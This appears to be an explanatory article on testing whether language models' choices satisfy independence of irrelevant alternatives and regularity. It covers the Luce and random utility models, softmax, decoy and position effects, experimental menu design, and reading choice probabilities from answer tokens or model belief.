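# Measuring violations of the independence of irrelevant alternatives in language models

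## What independence of irrelevant alternatives requires of a chooser that varies

Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) is a condition from the theory of choice. It requires, roughly, that adding a third option not change which of two others someone prefers. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, for example, should still do so when the café also sells lemonade. Economists and psychologists have used versions of the condition since the mid-twentieth century, both as a standard of consistency and as a convenient assumption in models of demand. Researchers now also apply it to language models, the AI systems that generate text, because people increasingly let these systems pick products, tools and investments from lists.

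The lemonade version assumes a customer who always orders the same thing. Real customers vary their orders, and language models can answer the same question differently on two occasions. The condition has to be about probabilities for choosers like these.

### Odds and the Luce model

A menu is the set of options in one question. An option's choice probability is the chance that the chooser picks it from a given menu, under fixed wording and settings. The odds of A against B are P(A)/P(B), and the log odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio, measured in nats. The log odds are zero when A and B are equally likely, 0.69 nats when the odds are 2 to 1, and −0.69 nats when the odds are 1 to 2.

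IIA requires the odds between A and B to be the same in every menu that contains both. The psychologist Duncan Luce introduced this form of the condition in 1959. *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues, 2020) explains that he started from a slightly different requirement, which applies when a large menu contains a smaller group of options that includes A. The probability of picking A from the large menu must equal the probability of picking something in the group from the large menu, times the probability of picking A when the group is the whole menu. This requirement is equivalent to the condition on odds.

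Luce also proved that, as long as no option ever has probability zero, only one kind of chooser can meet the requirement. Each option i has a fixed positive strength v(i), and its probability in a menu S is its share of the total:

P(i in S) = v(i) / (sum of v(j) over every option j in S)

Any option can serve as a reference. Let v(i) be the odds of choosing option i over it. If those odds never depend on the menu, the choice probabilities in every menu must be proportional to the same values v(i).

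Suppose A has strength 2 and B has strength 1. From the menu {A, B}, the chooser picks A with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3. Adding C, with strength 1, raises the total strength from 3 to 4, so A's probability falls to 1/2 and B's to 1/4. The odds between A and B are still 2 to 1, so a fall in A's probability when the menu grows is not by itself evidence against IIA.

### Regularity and random utility

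Regularity, a much weaker condition, requires that adding an option never raise the choice probability of an option already present. Caliari and Petri (2025), in *The Luce Model, Regularity, and Choice Overload*, credit it to Block and Marschak, whose *Random Orderings and Stochastic Theories of Response* (1959) appeared in print in 1960. The Luce model satisfies regularity because a new option increases the total strength without changing the strengths of the others.

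The random utility model falls between the two. It treats the chooser as if it had an urn full of complete rankings of all the options. For each choice, the chooser draws one ranking and takes the available option ranked highest. The urn can hold any mix of rankings, but the mix must be the same for every menu.

Every Luce chooser is equivalent to an urn of this kind. We can fill the urn by drawing the first place in each ranking in proportion to strength, then the second place from the remaining options in the same way, and so on. With strengths 2, 1 and 1 for A, B and C, the rankings ABC and ACB each get weight 1/4, BAC and CAB get 1/6 each, and BCA and CBA get 1/12 each. A comes first with probability 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, and it ranks above B in ABC, ACB and CAB, with probability 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/6 = 2/3. These match the Luce probabilities of choosing A from all three options and from A and B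 alone.

Any such urn satisfies regularity, whether or not it fits Luce's model. Saito's *Lecture Note on the Theory of Random Utility Models* (2019) gives a one-line proof. A ranking that puts A above everything else in the larger menu also puts A above everything else in the smaller one, so removing other options never lowers the share of rankings that favour A.

So the Luce model implies random utility, and random utility implies regularity. Neither converse holds, and it matters a good deal in practice that random utility does not imply the Luce model. Suppose a chooser picks A and B with probability 0.50 each, and adding C changes the probabilities to 0.45 for A, 0.30 for B and 0.25 for C. Regularity holds because neither A nor B became more likely, but the odds of A against B rose from 1 to 1.5, a log-odds shift of 0.41 nats, which violates IIA.

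This chooser may have nothing wrong with it, because a crowd of people who each have one fixed ranking can behave the same way. Suppose that of 100 people, 45 put A first, 30 put B first, 5 rank the options C, A, B, and 20 rank them C, B, A. Without C, the 5 join the 45 and the 20 join the 30, so A and B get 50 each. The crowd violates IIA because most of C's supporters have B as their second choice.

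Now suppose that adding a third option changes the probabilities from 0.50/0.50 to 0.58/0.32/0.10. The odds of A over B move further, to about 1.8, but more importantly, A's own probability rises. No urn of rankings can produce that rise, because if 58% of the rankings put A first among the three options, at least 58% put A above B, and the chooser should have picked A at least 58% of the time when only A and B were on offer. These choices therefore violate regularity, and so also violate random utility and IIA.

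Regularity and random utility differ less. With three options in total, any chooser who satisfies regularity across all the menus is also a random utility chooser, a result that Im (2024), in slides on Strzalecki's *Stochastic Choice Theory*, attributes to Block and Marschak. With four or more options, random utility requires inequalities beyond regularity.

### What people do

Human choosers violate these conditions in a few named patterns. In the attraction effect, an option is chosen more often when the menu gains a decoy that is clearly worse than that option but not clearly worse than its rival. In the compromise effect, an option is chosen more often when a new option makes it the middle of the range. In the similarity effect, a new option takes most of its share from the existing option it resembles, and near-copies are the extreme case.

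Violations can be large. Echenique, Saito and Tserenjigmid (2014), in *The Perception-Adjusted Luce Model*, give figures from a 1992 experiment by Simonson and Tversky on microwave ovens. Offered a cheap Emerson and a better Panasonic, 57% of subjects chose the Emerson and 43% the Panasonic. When a second, more expensive Panasonic was added, 27% chose the Emerson, 60% the first Panasonic and 13% the second. The log odds of the first Panasonic against the Emerson moved by about 1.1 nats, and the first Panasonic's share rose by 17 points, which no random utility model can reproduce. The same experimenters' compromise example, with three Minolta cameras, also violates regularity, since the middle model's share rose from 50% to 57% when the top model was added.

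*The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* (2025), a study from the Indian Institute of Technology Kanpur, recounts that in 1977 Luce could still describe regularity as the one axiom of rational choice that no data had contradicted. In 1982, Huber, Payne and Puto contradicted it by demonstrating the attraction effect in choices among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, films and television sets. The study also cites a careful 2021 test with real films that found no effect, and other tests that found the effect reversed.

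### A chooser that never varies

For someone who always makes the same choice from the same menu, IIA reduces to the rule that an option rejected from a menu must not become the choice when the menu grows. If a diner picks fish over steak and then learns that there is also chicken, IIA allows them to switch to chicken but not to steak.

Theorists disagree about which probabilistic condition best generalizes this rule. Caliari and Petri quote several who favor regularity, while Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues argue for Luce's axiom. They show that a chooser satisfies the axiom if and only if the options it might select are exactly the best ones under some fixed preference, and it breaks ties among them with probabilities that stay in proportion from menu to menu. The disagreement matters less for measurement than it might seem, because regularity and Luce's axiom differ only when choices vary.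 If every probability is 0 or 1, both reduce to the fish-and-steak rule.

The fish-and-steak rule can detect very little because it records only the favourite in each menu. Suppose adding C lowers the odds of A against B from 20:1 to 3:1. That shift of 1.9 nats is bigger than the one in the microwave experiment, but the rule would miss it because A is the favourite in both menus.

### How a language model picks an option

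A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A formula called softmax then turns them into probabilities. If u(i) is the logit of token i and T is a setting called the temperature, then

P(i) = exp(u(i)/T) / (sum of exp(u(j)/T) over every token j)

A lower temperature concentrates more of the probability on the top token. In the simplest experiments, the options are labeled A, B and C, and the model has to reply with one label, so its choice is a single token.

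The softmax formula is the Luce model with strength v(i) equal to exp(u(i)/T). The log odds of A against B are (u(A) − u(B))/T, which doesn't include any other token's logit. Buchanan and Foster (2026) explain the link to random utility in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*. Sampling from a softmax is mathematically the same as adding independent Gumbel-distributed noise to each logit and choosing the token with the highest total.

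Softmax guarantees IIA for a language model only when the prompt stays the same. Forbidding the token "C" at the output leaves the logits of A and B unchanged, so their odds are unchanged too. Offering a smaller menu, however, corresponds to deleting C from the prompt and running the model again. Every logit is a function of the whole input, and the softmax formula does not prevent u(A) and u(B) from changing by different amounts. Whether the odds stay the same across menus is therefore an empirical question.

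Even within one prompt, the guarantee covers only a single step, with all the earlier text fixed. Many current models write out some reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning varies. For example, the reasoning might lead half the time to probabilities of 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, and half the time to 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 for A, B and C. Overall, A then has a probability of 0.45 and B 0.15, a ratio of 3 to 1. If the token "C" is forbidden at the final step, softmax preserves the ratio of A to B within each half, but the second half becomes an even split. The overall probabilities are then 0.65 and 0.35, a ratio of less than 2 to 1.

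Tokens that are not on the menu can also make a model appear to violate regularity. The softmax runs over the whole vocabulary, so these tokens always get some probability. The amount is usually negligible, but Buchanan and Foster found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B put about a quarter of its probability outside the labels. A hypothetical model might give 0.30 each to A and B and 0.40 to stray tokens. Adding a third option, C, could make the question look more like a standard quiz, so that the model gives 0.32 to each of A, B and C and 0.04 to everything else. The odds of A against B have not changed, but A's raw probability has risen, in apparent violation of regularity, even though its share of the valid answers has fallen from a half to a third. Echenique and colleagues make the more general point that the Luce model can violate regularity once the chooser has the outside option of not choosing.

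### What happens when the prompt changes

How far the logits move depends a lot on how the system processes the options. *Clone-Invariant Choice Heads* (Ahmmed and Tuhin, 2026) compares several designs of "decision model", a type of system that outputs a probability for each option in one pass. One design scores each option in a separate branch, so adding an option cannot affect the logits of the others, and the softmax guarantee extends across menus. Other designs process the options together and use attention to mix information between them, so each option's score depends on the other options.

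Ahmmed and Tuhin's worked example of the second kind concerns a bank customer asking about a credit card. The model gave 0.911 to the correct category, card terms, and 0.030 to a category about finding cash machines, odds of about 31 to 1. When they added five paraphrases of the cash machine option, card terms fell to 0.169 and the original cash machine option rose to 0.580, odds of more than 3 to 1 the other way. A true Luce chooser would not have behaved like this, although they introduce the case as a weakness that softmax inherits from Luce's axiom. Adding five options, each as strong as the original cash machine option, would have lowered card terms only to about 0.79. Most of the drop came from changes in the logits, which shifted the log odds between the two original options by 4.7 nats even though their wording had not changed.

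That is one extreme case, picked to make a point. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) compares models more systematically, on tasks such as sorting bank queries by topic. For Kev-4B, which scores each option independently, adding one option typically shifted the log odds by 0.01 to 0.03 nats. For Qwen3.5-4B-Base, a general language model of similar size given all the options in its prompt, the typical shift was 0.70 to 1.10 nats, enough to double or triple the odds.

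An added option can cause a violation even if it is rarely chosen. *Measuring the Machine* (2026), which puts questions from the World Values Survey to language models, gives an example using the question "How important is family in your life?" With "not at all important" among the answers, a model might give 84% to "very important" and 7% to "not very important". Without it, the figures might be 75% and 15%, even though the model had given hardly any probability to the missing answer. Adding that answer therefore raises the probability of "very important" by nine points, which violates regularity as well as IIA.

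Buchanan and Foster looked for the same effect in choices between investment portfolios. All twelve models they tested assigned more probability to a portfolio with higher returns and lower risk than to one that was worse on both counts. But adding a third portfolio that was worse than both shifted the odds between the original two in every model. On an index where 1 means no shift, scores ranged from 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.12 for Gemma 4 31B.

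## Building menus that isolate the effect of the added option

A shift in the odds of A against B is evidence about the added option, C, only if nothing else important changed too. A and B may have looked close only by chance, C may be a sensible answer in its own right, and a longer list can change how a model responds to item order.

### Choosing the focal pair

The best focal pairs are near-ties. A log-odds shift of 0.5 nats moves a choice probability from 0.50 to 0.62, which a few hundred sampled answers are enough to detect. The same shift moves 0.98 to only 0.988, which takes thousands of answers to detect. Near-ties also make changes in the top choice more likely. When Rajput and colleagues added an option to questions for Jev, a commercial decision model, the model's top choice usually changed on 5–6% of all banking queries but on 14–16% of those where both focal options had substantial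 support.

Crosetto and Gaudeul (2016) note that nearly all decoy experiments on people also start from two options of equal value. Their method varies the difference in value to measure how strongly a decoy affects choices when one option is better than the other.

Near-ties between options can only be found by testing which one the model chooses, because making two options equal on paper does not guarantee a near-tie. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, had 17 models shop on a simulated website and put the better of two products in the cart. Being cheaper raised a product's chance of being chosen by Llama 4 Maverick by 30 percentage points in ordinary pairs. In pairs with identical customer ratings, the increase was 93 points, so equalising the ratings had made the choice almost one-sided.

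Position bias distorts choice probabilities most in near-tied pairs, which are also the best pairs for detecting a shift. When Cherep and colleagues equalised prices as well, many models relied on viewing order. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, being viewed first lowered a product's chance of being chosen by 2 points in the ordinary pairs and 47 points in the fully matched ones. Some of that increase may be arithmetic, since a fixed effect in nats changes a probability most when it starts near 0.50, but the bias interferes with the measurement either way.

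Experimenters must also use one set of answers to select near-tied pairs and another to measure the choice shares, both with and without the added option. Suppose a model picks A over B 70% of the time in every candidate pair, and adding C has no effect. An experimenter samples 20 answers per pair and keeps the pairs in which A won 9, 10 or 11 times. About 11% of pairs pass, and A's average share in them is 52.5%. The experimenter then adds C and collects new answers, and A's share returns to 70%. Compared with the answers used for selection, the log odds of A over B appear to rise by 0.75 nats and A's share by more than 17 points, which looks like a violation of regularity.

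This is regression to the mean. The selected pairs looked like near-ties only by chance in the first sample. Asking about them again without C removes the false shift, because A then comes out at about 70% both with and without C. If half the candidates leaned towards B instead, the false shifts would cancel in a signed average, but their average size would still be large.

Reading exact probabilities removes sampling noise, but a pair of options can still look balanced only because of its layout. A bias toward the first slot may offset the model's preference for the option in the second, and the pair will stop looking balanced once the order changes.

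Rajput and colleagues chose the labels to compare in a separate selection round and never used its answers as measurements. In that round, Jev saw the full list of labels in two random orders. For each text, they took the correct label as A and the wrong label with the highest average probability as B. They analysed shifts only for texts where both labels had a probability of at least 0.05. This left 647 of 2,500 texts, so their estimates describe the harder cases and may not hold for easy ones.

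### Choosing the added option

Buchanan and Foster's portfolio questions make a convenient illustration, because each option is just an expected return and a standard deviation, a measure of how widely the return varies. In their sample question, A has an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and B has 12% and 20%. Here are four kinds of option that an experimenter could add:

| Type of C | Example | What it can reveal |
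|---|---|---|
| Worse than both | 4% return, 25% standard deviation | Whether an option with no claim to be chosen moves the odds |
| Worse than B only | 11% return, 22% standard deviation | Attraction, if B gains on A |
| Similar to B but not worse | 13% return, 22% standard deviation | Similarity, if B loses ground to A |
| Off-topic | A recipe for lentil soup | Whether a longer list is enough to move the odds |

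Adding an option that is worse than both of the original options gives the cleanest test of IIA, and Buchanan and Foster used this kind. But it may still affect how people choose between the original two. In *The attraction effect and its explanations*, Castillo (2017) had 207 people choose between gambles. One pair was a 75% chance of £7.50 and a 55% chance of £12.50. A 35% chance of £7.50 is worse than both, but it also widens the range of probabilities on the menu. Additions like this lowered the share of people choosing the gamble with the larger prize by 4.5 percentage points. The evidence is weak, but it suggests that people gave more weight to the probabilities when the range was wider.

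Castillo also tried a third option that avoids this problem by copying the worse value of each attribute. In the example, it would be a 55% chance of £7.50. This option is no better than either gamble on either attribute, and it does not widen the range of either one. Castillo compared separate groups of people and found no reliable effect from adding it. A similar option is useful in tests of language models for checking the effect of merely making the menu longer.

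Adding an option that is worse than only one of the focal pair should shift choices toward that one, but this attraction effect does not always happen. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, ran 19 experiments with realistic products and found no attraction effect in any of them. Some decoys made people less likely to choose the option the decoy resembled. One brand of spring water fell from 70% of choices to 52% when the menu also included a bottle called Duck Fart Spring Water.

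The format of the menu seems to matter as well. In one of Frederick and colleagues' experiments with gambles, a decoy doubled its target's share from 14% to 28% when the chances of winning appeared as numbers. When a shaded wheel showed the chances instead, the target's share was 24% without the decoy and 26% with it. These results are about people, but they suggest that a menu is most likely to produce an attraction effect if it lists attributes as numbers.

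In many classification tasks, the options have no attributes to compare, so none can be worse than another on every attribute. Rajput and colleagues instead used similarity of meaning, measured with a separate language model. For each text, they tried adding a label from an unrelated field, a random label from the same list, the label closest to A, the label closest to B, and a paraphrase of B. The paraphrase is as good an answer as B, so adding it shows how a model divides probability between two names for the same thing.

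In the other cases, C should not be a plausible best answer. The simplest check is to count how often the chooser picks it. Castillo's subjects chose a decoy 10 times in 5,794 choices. In *Gaze-dependent evidence accumulation predicts multi-alternative risky choice behaviour*, another experiment with gambles, people picked dominated decoys in 2% of trials. Frederick and colleagues' decoys did worse on this check, drawing up to 13% of choices. One of the most popular was a hotel room with slightly plainer decor than another room at the same price.

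C's share of choices limits how far ordinary substitution can move the odds of A against B. Suppose A and B start at 0.50 each and C takes a share c entirely from B. The odds of A against B become 0.50/(0.50 − c). If c is 0.10, the log odds move by 0.22 nats, and if c is 0.01, they move by 0.02 nats. So if the log odds shift by 0.3 nats and C draws only 1% of choices, choices moving from B to C can't account for the shift.

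When the decoy's share is not negligible, Frederick and colleagues add it to the share of whichever focal option makes the apparent effect smaller. The bottled water decoy drew 2%, so they would add that to the target's share and count its fall as 70% to 54%, which was still statistically clear.

A low share is not a complete check, because C could be a correct answer that the model overlooks. Rajput and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude review 300 of the similar labels blind, and they dropped the four it flagged as plausibly correct. They estimate that about 15 more remained among the texts they analysed and slightly inflated the shifts.

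The opposite problem occurs when the model fails to detect that C is worse than B on every count. Experimenters can check for this by offering only B and C. If the model picks C half the time, the absence of an attraction effect in the larger menu means very little.

### Controlling position and label

Buchanan and Foster measured position bias with 170 menus in which A and B were the same portfolio. An unbiased model would split its probability evenly between the two labels. Llama 3.1 8B came closest, averaging roughly 58 to 42, while GPT-4o gave over 99% to one label. Six of the seven open-weight models favoured the first option.

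To correct for this, they present each menu twice, with the two portfolios swapped. Since the labels change hands, let us call the portfolios Steady (5% return) and Growth (12% return). Let g₁ be the log odds of label A against label B when Steady is A, and g₂ the same log odds when Growth is A. Then

preference for Steady = (g₁ − g₂)/2

A bonus for label A raises g₁ and g₂ by the same amount, so the subtraction removes it. A preference for Steady raises g₁ and lowers g₂, so it counts twice in the difference, which is why the formula divides by two.

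Suppose g₁ is 1.4 and g₂ is 0.6. The model then picks Steady 80% of the time in the first layout and 35% in the second. Half the difference between g₁ and g₂ is 0.4 nats, which corresponds to picking Steady 60% of the time without the label's bonus. That bonus is half the sum, or 1.0 nat.

Averaging the two probabilities instead would understate the preference when the bonus is large. Here the average is 58%, which is a similar answer, but with a bonus of 5 nats it would be 50.3%, while the half difference would still be 0.4 nats. The half difference assumes that the bonus is the same whichever portfolio comes first. Swapping the portfolios changes place and letter together, so it cancels both effects but can't show whether the model favours the place or the letter.

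Three options have six possible orders. Averaging the log odds of A against B over all six accounts for position, because each option appears in each slot equally often. If the slot bonuses are fixed, the two orders A, B, C and B, A, C are enough, because A and B trade places while C stays third.

The position of C can still matter. Putting it last keeps the focal options in the same positions and under the same letters as in the pair, while putting it first moves both down one position and, if the letters follow the order, changes their letters. Either placement also requires changing the instruction from "A or B" to "A, B or C". Rajput and colleagues tested all six orders and put C last in their main comparison. A label similar to B moved the odds towards A by 0.10 nats when it came last and by 0.18 when it came first. For a paraphrase of B, the shifts were 0.36 and 0.57 nats. Because these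 differences are so large, experimenters should choose the main placement before seeing any results.

### Models that follow the slot

Some models choose almost entirely by an option's position. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) tested 28 models on 3,600 booking tasks built from 179 real New York hotels. Half the tasks offered two hotels and half offered three. Each task listed every hotel's price, star rating, review score and seven other attributes, and came in two orders. All models ran at temperature zero.

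Kireyev measures the first-shown rate, which is the share of choices that go to whichever of two reference hotels is listed earlier, excluding choices of the third hotel. A model that chooses only by the hotels' attributes scores 50%, because each reference hotel is listed before the other equally often. A model that always chooses the first slot scores 100%. Kireyev classed any model scoring outside 15% to 85% as locked to a position.

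Five models failed: Llama 3.2 1B (100%), Mistral 7B (99.5%), Qwen3 0.6B (98.5%), and Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B (88.2% each). The next highest score was 80.7%, for Mistral-Nemo 12B, so any cutoff between 80.7% and 88.2% would fail the same five. All five are small open-weight models, but closed models can have the same problem. In Cherep and colleagues' web shop, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Nano was about 90 percentage points more likely to buy a product if it viewed that product first.

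At a temperature of 0.7, four of the five models still chose by position. The first-shown rate of the fifth, Qwen3 0.6B, fell to 52%, but its choices had almost no connection to the hotels' attributes. A first-shown rate near 50% can therefore result from random picking.

Counterbalancing the order, so that each option comes first equally often, can hide a model's habit of choosing by position. If a model always picks the first of two options, A scores 0.50 averaged over both orders, no matter what A and B are. This would matter little if the habit stayed the same as the menu grew, but it may change. Kireyev found that Llama 3.1 8B took the first hotel in about 93% of two-hotel tasks and only 61% of five-hotel tasks.

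Suppose, then, that with three options our model follows its habit 60% of the time. Otherwise it chooses on the merits, picking A 80% of the time, B 20% and C never. If C is always last, A's share is

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.62

and B's is 0.38. A has gained 12 points, the odds have shifted by 0.49 nats, and C has not drawn a single choice. It looks like a perfect decoy effect, but any third option would have done the same. Running all six orders doesn't solve the problem. A would then have 0.52, B 0.28 and C 0.20, so A's share would still be higher than in the pair, and the odds shift would be even larger, at 0.62 nats.

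Strictly speaking, these averaged choices violate both IIA and regularity, but attributing the violation to C's qualities would be a mistake. Excluding locked models reduces the risk of this mistake but does not remove it, since Mistral-Nemo 12B passed Kireyev's test and still chose the first of five hotels 56% of the time.

Exact probabilities can sometimes reveal a preference that is hidden by a model's habit of choosing the first slot. Suppose the habit adds a fixed 7 nats to the first slot's log-odds, on top of a 4-to-1 preference for A. Sampled answers would go to the first slot more than 99% of the time in either order, but half the difference between the first slot's log-odds in the two orders would recover the preference of 1.39 nats. Exact probabilities would not help with a model that sometimes ignores the options altogether.

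### Comparing menus of equal size

A better remedy is to keep the number of options constant. Both menus contain A, B and a decoy, but the decoy is worse than only A in one menu and worse than only B in the other. If the decoy stays in the same slot, our slot-following model gives A 0.62 in both menus, and the false effect disappears. If a model chooses A more often with A's decoy than with B's, the length of the list can't be the reason.

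Castillo compared this equal-sized design with the more common one, which adds a single decoy to a pair. With standard decoys, the equal-sized comparison gave an attraction effect of 6.8 points. Adding one decoy at a time gave 5.3 points for the safer gamble and 1.0 for the riskier one, and only the effect for the safer gamble was statistically significant. When nobody picks the decoys, whatever B gains from its own decoy is a loss for A, so the equal-sized figure is larger mostly because it adds the two effects together.

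The comparison is also a valid test of IIA, since both menus contain A and B. But it will miss a violation if both decoys shift the odds of choosing A over B by the same amount in the same direction. The odds will then be equal in the two menus, even though they differ from the odds when only A and B are offered.

Comparing a menu that contains A's decoy with one that contains B's can't test regularity, because neither menu is a subset of the other. Suppose A's share is 0.55 with its own decoy and 0.45 with B's. If A's share is 0.50 when only A and B are offered, its decoy raised its share, which violates regularity. If that share is 0.60, both decoys lowered it, and A's shares don't violate regularity. Testing regularity therefore also requires the two-option menu, but then the model's habit of choosing certain positions could again bias the comparison. A fourth menu with a neutral third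 option helps separate the effect of the decoy from the effect of having three options.

### Assigning the menus

All these comparisons assume that the experimenter decides which menu appears when. Usage logs are an easy source of choices from many menus, but they can produce large false effects. Wang (2026), in *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus*, gives the example of a delivery app with a sushi restaurant, Aki, and a pizzeria, Bella Napoli. Half the users always prefer sushi from Aki, and half always prefer the pizza. The app then adds Chiyo, an expensive sushi restaurant that nobody orders from, and shows it to 90% of the sushi lovers and 10% of the pizza lovers.

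In the logs, Aki gets 10% of the orders when Chiyo is absent and 90% when it is present. The log odds differ by 4.4 nats, four times the shift in the microwave oven experiment, although adding Chiyo did not change anyone's preferences. If the app had assigned menus at random, Aki would have received 50% of the orders with or without Chiyo on the menu. Wang proves that rational choosers can produce any pattern of choices if their preferences influence which menus they see.

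Menus that depend on who is choosing may already have misled researchers. *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice* (2021) examines two San Francisco survey datasets that contain violations of regularity. Analysts had filled in each respondent's menu based on personal details, and the paper argues that this is a more likely explanation for the violations than any real effect of the options on one another.

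Prompts to a single language model can express different preferences, much as people have different tastes. Users who ask a shopping agent for something cheap will tend to get menus with more cheap products, and the same request pushes the agent towards a cheap option. In the logs, the extra cheap products would appear to have made the agent more likely to choose a cheap option.

If logs record how often each menu appeared, they can be used to calculate limits on what an experiment would have found, as Wang shows. Aki's share would have been exactly 50% without Chiyo and between 45% and 50% with it, which rules out a decoy effect.

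An experiment is easy to run with a language model, and in one respect easier than with people. Castillo showed the pair and the pair with a decoy to separate groups, because people who saw both might guess the purpose. A language model can answer the same question with both menus in separate sessions, as in Buchanan and Foster's experiments, so that neither answer can influence the other. The rest of the prompt, including the user's request, can then stay the same.

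## Reading choice probabilities from tokens, repeated samples or stated numbers

The experimenter needs a probability for each option in each menu. They can ask the same question many times and count the answers, read the probability of the answer token in a single reply, or ask the model how likely it is to choose each option.

Counting choices over repeated samples is the safest method, because it measures choices directly and works with any model, including those that reason before they answer. But each call yields only one choice, so detecting small shifts takes many calls. Token probabilities can replace dozens of those calls if the experimenter reads them at the right point in the reply. Asking the model to state its choice probabilities also takes few calls, but the stated numbers can differ greatly from how often the model actually chooses each option.

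### Reading the answer token

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, give a simple example of the token method. They showed five models pairs of one-sentence descriptions of wrongdoing, labelled 1 and 2, and asked for only the number of the morally worse one. Because the first token of the reply was the whole answer, one call per question was enough.

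For a menu of options labelled A, B and C, the procedure is as follows:

1. Ask the question at a temperature of 1, so that the probabilities come straight from the unscaled logits.
2. Find the token that settles the choice. If the model replies with a bare label, it is the first token. In "I would choose B", it is the fourth.
3. At that position, add up the probabilities of all the tokens that stand for the same option, such as "A" and " A" with a space in front.
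4. Divide each option's total by the total for the whole menu, so that the options' probabilities sum to 1.

Failing to add the probabilities of an option's label with and without a leading space can make a model appear to have a preference it doesn't have. Suppose a model gives 0.45 to "A", 0.05 to " A", 0.30 to "B" and 0.20 to " B". Each option totals 0.50, but the versions without a space give odds of 1.5 to 1 for A, or 0.41 nats. This error cancels out of the odds shift only if it is the same in both menus. It may differ because adding an option changes the layout of the prompt, which can change how the model begins its reply.

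The label "A" is also an English word, so a reply that starts with "A" could continue "A safer choice would be B". Digits, which Wasson and colleagues used, avoid this problem.

Commercial providers usually return only the most probable tokens at each position. OpenAI's developer reference page *Create chat completion* sets the limit at 20 and notes that the list may be shorter. If an option is missing from the list, we know only that its probability is no higher than that of the last token listed. This is another reason to choose nearly tied focal pairs, because both options will then be near the top.

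### Probability outside the menu

The fourth step discards any probability the model assigned to other tokens, which was very little in Wasson and colleagues' study. On average, the two labels received 0.9999 of the probability in GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V3.2, 0.989 in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.984 in Llama 4. Gemini sometimes assigned probability to words like "Both" and "Neither", but never more than 0.074%.

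When stray tokens take more than this, the verdict on regularity can depend on whether the experimenter renormalises, as in this hypothetical case:

| | A | B | C | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two options, raw | 0.40 | 0.40 | – | 0.20 |
| Three options, raw | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Two options, renormalised | 0.50 | 0.50 | – | – |
| Three options, renormalised | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.06 | – |

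Only the raw figures violate regularity. The log odds of A against B rise by 0.12 nats in both the raw and renormalised figures, so the IIA test gives the same result, because renormalising divides the probabilities of A and B by the same number.

The right version depends on what answers the other tokens begin. If they begin refusals or answers like "neither", then not choosing is a separate option that belongs in both menus, and A's rise from 0.40 to 0.45 is a real violation. If they begin sentences that go on to name an option, their probability belongs to the options named. Until we know how it divides, A's full probability could be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.60 in the smaller menu and from 0.45 to 0.55 in the larger one. These ranges overlap, so the first token alone can't show whether A's probability rose.

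Renormalising assumes that the longer replies favour the same options as the short ones, in the same proportions. Suppose that when offered A and B, a model gives a bare label 40% of the time and picks A in three quarters of those replies. In the other 60% it starts with "I would choose" and then picks A only a quarter of the time. A's choice probability is

0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.45

but the first token, once renormalised, gives 0.75.

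Now suppose adding C makes the model write full sentences 80% of the time, although it never picks C. A's choice probability falls to 0.35, and the log odds of A against B fall by 0.42 nats. The first-token odds are 3 to 1 in both menus, so an experimenter who read only those would miss the violation.

Researchers who count answers still have to decide what to do with replies that fall outside the menu. Dropping refusals and unreadable answers from a sample amounts to renormalising, so it can hide or create a regularity violation in the same way. The share of such replies is therefore worth reporting for each menu.

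### Model belief

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, offer a way to use token probabilities when the answer comes partway through a reply. They let the model write freely and find what they call the pivot token, the first token that unambiguously settles the choice. They then renormalise the probabilities at that position. If P(j) is the probability of option j there, the model belief in j is

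b(j) = P(j) / (sum of P(k) over every option k in the menu)

The name is only a label, and Sun and Zhang take no position on whether language models have beliefs.

The pivot's position can vary between replies. In one experiment, GPT-4o chose between two diaper brands, Pampers and Huggies. Some replies began "I would choose" and others "Based on the information provided, I would choose". The pivot was the sixth token on average, with a standard deviation of almost five tokens.

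Sun and Zhang found the pivot by scanning each reply for the first token that identified an option. This works for simple replies but would fail on "Huggies fit well, but I would buy Pampers". For such replies, their software can start scanning only after a marker such as "Answer:", or use a second language model to find the pivot.

Sun and Zhang prove that the average belief matches the share of replies that choose each option, even though the text before the pivot varies. If the next token settles the choice, then after any given text before the pivot, the model picks j with probability b(j). The overall probability of choosing j is the average of b(j) over all possible texts, which is the mean belief in j.

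The proof requires unbiased sampling, where the model draws each token in proportion to its probability. In practice, this means using a temperature of 1 and not excluding unlikely tokens. At other settings, the equality can fail.

The mean belief is also a more precise estimate than the share of choices. Record a reply as 1 if it chooses j and 0 if it doesn't. The variance of that record has two parts:

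variance of choice = variance of b(j) + average of b(j) × (1 − b(j))

The first part comes from differences in the text that leads up to the pivot. The second comes from the random draw at the pivot, and using beliefs removes it. If every reply reached the pivot with A at 0.60, the belief from a single reply would give the exact choice probability, whereas a single sampled choice would have a variance of 0.24.

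### How much sampling model belief saves

Sun and Zhang fixed the price of Huggies at 30 cents per diaper and varied the price of Pampers from 25 to 40 cents. They ran each of the 16 prices 1,000 times. The model could also buy neither brand, but it never did. The mean beliefs and the choice shares gave almost the same demand curve. Averaged over the prices, the variance was 0.1109 for choices and 0.0046 for beliefs, so counting choices would take about 24 times as many replies to be as precise as averaging beliefs.

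They then used smaller samples to estimate price sensitivity, which measures how much less likely the model is to choose an option when its price rises. To get within 10% of the full-sample estimate 95% of the time, they needed 5 replies per price with beliefs and 93 with choices, about 19 times as many. To get within 5%, they needed 16 with beliefs and 383 with choices, about 24 times as many.

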